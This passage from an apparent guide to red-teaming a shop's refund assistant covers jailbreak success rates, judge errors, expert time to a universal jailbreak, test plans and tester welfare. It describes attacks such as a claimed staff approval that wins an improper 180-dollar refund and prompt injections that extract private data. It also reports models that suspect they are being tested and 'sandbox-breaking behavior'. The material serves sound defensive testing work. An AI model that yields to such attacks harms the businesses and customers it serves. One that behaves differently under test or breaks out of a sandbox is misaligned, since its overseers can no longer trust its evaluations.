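Plain repetition can therefore rival an elaborate attack. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B chat 50 times at a high temperature. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods used the same requests. On that model, its best method succeeded on 88 per cent of them, while most methods stayed below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Still, it would be worth having the shop's tester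 ask plainly for the refund the same number of times before crediting a success to the claimed staff approval.

#### Prompts that don't test the rule

A comparison can also fail if the test requests don't break the rule they are supposed to test. The 160 requests were meant to violate the usage policies of large model providers. The study of 17 methods reported success rates above 80 per cent for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy prohibited such uses.

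Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy. Complying with one of the requests would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Several were only questions about whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material for particular groups, so a model could answer "yes" without writing any. Other readers might classify some of the borderline requests differently, but the high success rate is weak evidence of how often the models broke the policy.

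Differences between categories are just as hard to interpret. A model may seem more likely to break its rules on politics than its rules on crime only because the political requests were milder.

The choice of requests can also favour one model over another. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The system card explains that OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models, so those models are expected to score low. If the 59 per cent comes from prompts of this kind, some of the gap reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts. The company tried to make the test somewhat fairer by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to train Astra.

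OpenAI also warns against comparing scores from different system cards, because its policies, judges and test sets change. The shop should likewise rerun old attacks on both versions of its assistant instead of comparing a new report with last year's.

#### Judges that err differently

A comparison of two systems can be unfair even when the same judge scores both, because the judge's recall and false-alarm rate may differ between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true violation rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. Yet the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent, so the second system wrongly appears less safe. This happens if the judge catches 76 per cent of the first system's violations and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its harmless replies, but catches 90 per cent of the second system's violations and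 wrongly flags 30 per cent of its harmless replies.

Changing the judge can even reverse which model looks safer. The paper cites a 2024 study of jailbreaks by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Under a rule-based judge, their attack succeeded 24 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge model, the rates were 64 per cent on Haiku and 36 per cent on Sonnet.

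Judging errors can also distort comparisons between attacks. An attack that adds strings of gibberish may produce confused replies, which some judges wrongly count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack. This usually requires a record of every attempt, because testers often can't correct a published total afterwards.

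The paper applies these requirements only to tests that produce rates for comparison. If the shop wants to know whether its assistant can pay 180 dollars against the rules, one confirmed payment is enough to show that it can.

### Expert time to first success

Alongside success rates, the UK AI Security Institute measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. The institute has found one for every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail result would be the same for all of them. The time needed can still show differences between systems.

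AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares attempts to get answers to requests about biological misuse from two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first system, but more than seven hours and a newly developed attack for the second. The institute estimates a roughly 40-fold difference.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That claim is broad for a comparison of two systems on one kind of request. AISI says that progress has been uneven, with much less for requests outside biological misuse and for models whose weights are public. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of its red team, the time to jailbreak recent models from different providers ranges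 from about 30 minutes to five hours. Some kinds of request took the team only about 10 minutes.

The most recent published time appears to be from May 2026. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, says the team got the newest ChatGPT to provide hacking tips in about six hours. This is probably the test of GPT-5.5 described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, in which experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn tasks where the model acted as an agent. Six hours for hacking and seven for biology don't show that safeguards have become weaker, because the requests and the systems were different.

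Expert time measures something an attacker has to spend, allows the tester to adapt, and doesn't depend on a list of attack texts. But the result depends heavily on the tester. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the one on the second system. An expert who had attacked a similar system the week before might be much faster.

The time one tester takes to succeed is also a very imprecise estimate of the average. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, one success after seven hours would be compatible with an average from about 2 to nearly 280 hours. Several experts would have to attack the same system independently to narrow that range. The report should include those who failed. If two testers succeed after two and five hours and a third gives up after 20, averaging only the successes gives 3.5 hours, which makes the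 system look easier to break than it was.

Automation makes human hours harder to interpret. During the anthrax test that the New York Times observed, the experts used a program to send the chatbot thousands of questions and prompts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert who starts such a program may do little work while it makes many attempts, so the report should also include the number of queries and the computing cost.

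A fast jailbreak doesn't necessarily mean a serious risk either. The institute notes that its measure of compliance doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The shop can avoid this problem by stopping the timer only when the dummy payment account shows an unauthorised refund.

The time needed to find an attack is also a poor guide to how long it takes to use one. Suppose an expert needs three hours to come up with the claimed staff approval, which then works in 30 per cent of new conversations. A customer who reads about it online can skip those three hours and get the refund in three or four conversations on average.

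## Which test answers which question, and at what cost?

The shop has a limited testing budget. No single method covers all three of its concerns, which are its server, the faults it has already repaired and the arguments customers have not thought of yet, so it must decide when to use each method.

| Method | Question it answers | What a clean result means | How often to run it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
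| Conventional scanner | Does the software around the model have known faults? | The scanner recognised no catalogued fault on the hosts it reached | Weekly or monthly, and after every repair | A login for the scanner; time to check false alarms |
| Scripted language-model scanner | Does the assistant still refuse these particular messages? | The judge reported no violation in the replies to this list | At every release and every change of model, system prompt or tools | Model use; upkeep of the list; reading flagged replies and a sample of the rest |
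| Adaptive automated tester | Can this program reach a stated goal within a set number of attempts? | This program failed within that budget | Before major releases and regularly between them | Much more model use; writing goals and criteria; checking successes by hand |
| Human tester | Can a skilled person cause harm, including in ways that nobody listed? | These people found nothing in the hours they had | When a feature or policy is new, or a failure would be serious | Scarce skilled labour; uneven effort; exposure to distressing material |

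Adaptive programs and people can find many of the same faults, but someone has to give a program a specific goal, such as getting a 180-dollar refund. The shop can ask a person to look for ways the assistant could hurt the business.

### What to repeat at every release

A scripted scan is cheap enough to run after every change, and it sends the same messages each time. If the assistant refused them all last month and now complies with some, the shop knows that something has got worse, even if those messages are a poor guide to what a determined customer could do.

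A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Thezvi's blog commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card as reporting that jailbreak resistance had fallen and that OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests both models refuse.

A new model can also improve on some subjects and get worse on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in conversations of several turns, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. An average over all these subjects could have shown no change.

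The system prompt also affects the results. In its July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on its own website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than with no system prompt. An organization that writes its own system prompt therefore can't rely on either result.

### When to pay for people

Suppose the shop wants to let the assistant change delivery addresses. Its test script doesn't cover addresses, and neither does an attack program whose only goal is a refund, so someone has to think of the risk that a customer might redirect another customer's parcel.

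People are also needed where the policy is unclear, because a program can't score anything until the rule is settled. The shop's owner still has to decide whether promising 180 dollars without paying it breaks a rule, and a tester can help by bringing back several borderline promises for the owner to judge.

Whether a human test is worth its price depends on how much harm a failure could cause. If a test costs 6,000 dollars and each improper refund costs the shop 130 dollars, the test has to prevent about 46 improper refunds to recover its cost. A daily cap on refunds may be a better use of the money. If the assistant could disclose every customer's address, preventing a single incident could justify the expense.

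### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's testing team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. The number and variety of products had made fully manual testing "impractical", so the team built PyRIT to automate part of the work. Automation also let the testers repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely it was to succeed.

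The team still relied on people to choose the risks, design attacks on whole systems and recognise new kinds of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the damage a product could do and work backwards to possible attacks. In one operation, testers used hand-written prompt injections to discover a system's internal functions, got the system to write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private data. Scoring single messages one by one would have missed this attack, because the damage depended on the combination of steps.

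Judging some replies also took specialist knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that a judge model works well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but is less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where they turned to experts. The testers also played users in distress, including one who had lost a relative, and considered how such a person might take the reply.

Conventional faults also appeared. A video-processing product contained an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common media library, which let an attacker use a malicious video file to make the server send requests to internal systems. Updating the library fixed the fault. A scanner with the right signature could have flagged the old version without anyone talking to a model.

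These lessons come from a company testing its own products. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't count how many faults people and programs each found, so the paper shows how an experienced team divides the work, but not that this division is the best one. They also aim only to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. For the shop, that means each improper refund should take a customer more than 130 dollars' worth of effort.

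### A test plan for the shop

Before launch, the shop runs a conventional scan with a login and fixes what it finds. It moves the 50-dollar limit into the refund tool's code. Two testers then spend three days on the copy of the shop, mostly on unclear rules and other customers' data. At night, an adaptive program works on the goals and ideas they wrote down during the day.

After launch, the conventional scan runs every week and the script runs at every release. The adaptive program gets a fixed monthly budget so the shop can compare results from month to month. The testers return when the assistant gains a tool, when the refund policy changes, and at least once a year.

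The script can be fairly small. Forty attack conversations and ten honest requests, each repeated 20 times, make 1,000 conversations. At three minutes each, a person would need 50 hours to type them, which rules out doing it by hand at every release. Twenty repetitions also have a limit. If a change raises an attack's success rate from zero to 10 per cent, the script will catch it with a probability of

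1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent.

For a rise to 5 per cent, the probability is only 64 per cent.

#### Turning a human finding into a scripted check

The testers' main finding was that the assistant paid 180 dollars when a customer claimed staff approval. To turn this into a scripted check, they save the messages that worked and write versions with different names, orders and reasons, and a program can produce more. They then define what counts as a failure, checking the tool log for payments and using a judge model to detect promises.

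The next step is to run the check on the unrepaired assistant. If it finds nothing there, it can't detect the fault and so can't test the repair. Once the unrepaired version fails the check and the repaired one passes, testers add it to the list they run for every release.

Using a fixed script weakens the payment part of the test very little, because the limit is now in code and can be tested with one direct request to the refund tool. The promise part loses much more because the script can't adapt to the assistant's replies. The tester gave a case number when the assistant asked for one, so the script now sends that number in its third message. After a change of model, the assistant might ask for the manager's name instead. The script would still send the case number, the conversation would stall, and the check would pass, although a real customer would have given a name.

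A developer can also make the check pass by training the model on those exact messages, but every other wording may still work as well as before. The shop should therefore withhold some of the versions from whoever makes the repair.

Another option is to store the testers' plan instead of their exact words, and have an attacker model carry it out in each new conversation. The attacker model can then respond to whatever the assistant asks. This test costs more to run, and its success rate also depends on the attacker model, so upgrading the attacker can make the assistant appear to have gotten worse.

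### How OpenAI and Anthropic combine the tests

Large developers follow a similar sequence. When testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds as regression tests, then attacked the model with its newest automated attackers. The system card has separate sections for static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. It also includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, but these cover the model's own conduct, not its resistance to jailbreaks. The gap between OpenAI's and Gray Swan's prompt-injection results for Astra shows why a developer needs more than one kind of test.

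One card from Anthropic likewise separates fixed single requests, multi-turn tests, outside red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, in which the company pays outsiders for faults they find. The figures for its 2026 models come from several different kinds of test:

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | Internal testers and an outside bug bounty, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
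| Fable 5 (June) | Adaptive injection attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 (July) | Injection attacks on a browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's injection test, 15 attempts | 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing without a jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of producing one, this would put the average time to a first success above roughly 330 hours. But an expert is more likely than a beginner to find a jailbreak in an hour, and the total doesn't show how many hours came from each. The same problem affects a 2025 VentureBeat figure of more than 5,000 hours of testing on GPT-5 by over 400 people. That averages about 12 hours per person, but a few people could have worked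 for months while the rest did very little.

The meaning of the coding figures in Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Fable 5 card depends on the unit. If 0.41 per cent is the share of scenarios that the attacker ever broke, the model did very well. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, the attacker could break as many as 56 per cent of scenarios with 200 independent attempts on each.

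The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures for Opus 5. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. Opus 5's 2.0 per cent and Astra's 8.5 per cent both come from Gray Swan and both allow 15 attempts, but comparing them would also require the same attacks, the same judge and the same safeguards around each model.

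Independent research on two of these models supports spending more on adaptive tests. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models*, Franco used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models check every apparent success by majority vote. Both models resisted most attacks. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from programs that revised their attempts.

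A newer difficulty for all tests of a model's behaviour is that the model may suspect it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Both versions said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The shop's copy should therefore look as much like the live shop as possible, with plausible customers and orders. Checks for an outdated OpenSSL library don't have this problem, because the library has the same fault whether or not anyone is testing it.

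### What payment-card rules and AI law require

The shop accepts cards, so it already has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which treats scans and penetration tests as separate duties. The standard applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data, or can affect its security. Card companies and banks enforce it through contracts.

The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, explains in *For vulnerability scans, what is meant by "quarterly"* that Requirement 11.3 obliges an organisation to complete internal and external scans, and any required repairs, at least once every three months. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, says internal scans are also due after any significant change. An approved outside company carries out the external scans, which the organisation passes only if it has fixed every fault with a CVSS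 score above 3.9.

Blaze Infosec summarises Requirement 11.4 as calling for internal and external penetration tests at least every 12 months and after significant changes to infrastructure or applications. Software Secured points out that a clean scan does not satisfy this requirement. Both companies sell penetration tests, but the council's own slides also distinguish penetration tests from scans. In *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, Young says that a penetration test "complements but does not replace scans".

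This is a useful precedent for scheduling frequent scans, less frequent penetration tests and extra work after a significant change. It would make sense for the shop to count a new model as such a change. But the standard exists to protect card data, so a shop could pass both tests and still have an assistant that pays 180 dollars to anyone who mentions an approval.

AI law is less specific about methods. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. The developer's tests won't cover the shop's refund policy. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order promoted red teaming of AI, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

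Official guidance changes faster than law. After GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The advice is about attacks on networks, so for the shop it is mainly a reason to repeat the conventional scan and penetration test.

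### The people who do the testing

Some of this work harms testers, who may spend their days provoking and reading violent or abusive text. The repetition is also tiring. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers need mental health support and a way to step back from such material. The refund test doesn't involve this kind of text, but a test of how the assistant responds to threats or talk of self-harm would.

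*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes a workforce that includes employed specialists, outsourced contractors, gig workers paid per task and unpaid volunteers. These workers' expertise and pay differ widely, so two tests of the same length can involve very different effort. Companies have three reasons to automate the work: to save money and time, to spare people from distressing material and to test more systems.

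Zhang and colleagues accept these benefits but argue that automation can erode the expertise it depends on. They draw on the history of content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social media. Platforms automated much of it to cut costs and handle more posts. Moderators had to keep up with the faster pace without better support, and many left. Faulty automatic flags could also fill their queues with harmless posts. Zhang and colleagues warn that testers could likewise lose the chance to build skills and make their own decisions.

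This is an argument from analogy, and the paper doesn't measure whether testers lose skill when they use automated tools. The analogy is also imperfect, since moderators mostly apply an existing policy, while testers look for failures that nobody has described. The effect is still plausible, because if a program finds all the easy faults, beginners get less practice, and after a few years a testing team may struggle to hire anyone who can find the hard ones.

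Human testers can't cover the volume. No tester the shop could afford could get through a script of 1,000 conversations at every release, and Microsoft, with far more money, reached the same conclusion. Programs are also cheap to run. In the UK AI Security Institute's network test, a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost 168 dollars, or roughly 11 dollars an hour. The test was an attack on computers rather than a conversation, and the price covers only the model's use, not the five months the institute spent building the network.

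Zhang and colleagues don't dispute the need for volume. They make two proposals that keep people in charge of the parts that need judgment. Programs would generate variations on attacks that experts devise, and new testers would train on gradually more severe material.

The shop can protect its testers' skills cheaply by having them work for the first day without seeing the program's results. This also gives it a rough estimate of what everyone missed. Suppose the testers find 8 faults, the program finds 10, and 4 are the same. If the two searches were independent, the estimated total would be

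8 × 10 / 4 = 20.

The shop would know of 14 faults, and about 6 would remain. The real number is probably higher, because faults that are easy for everyone to find increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.
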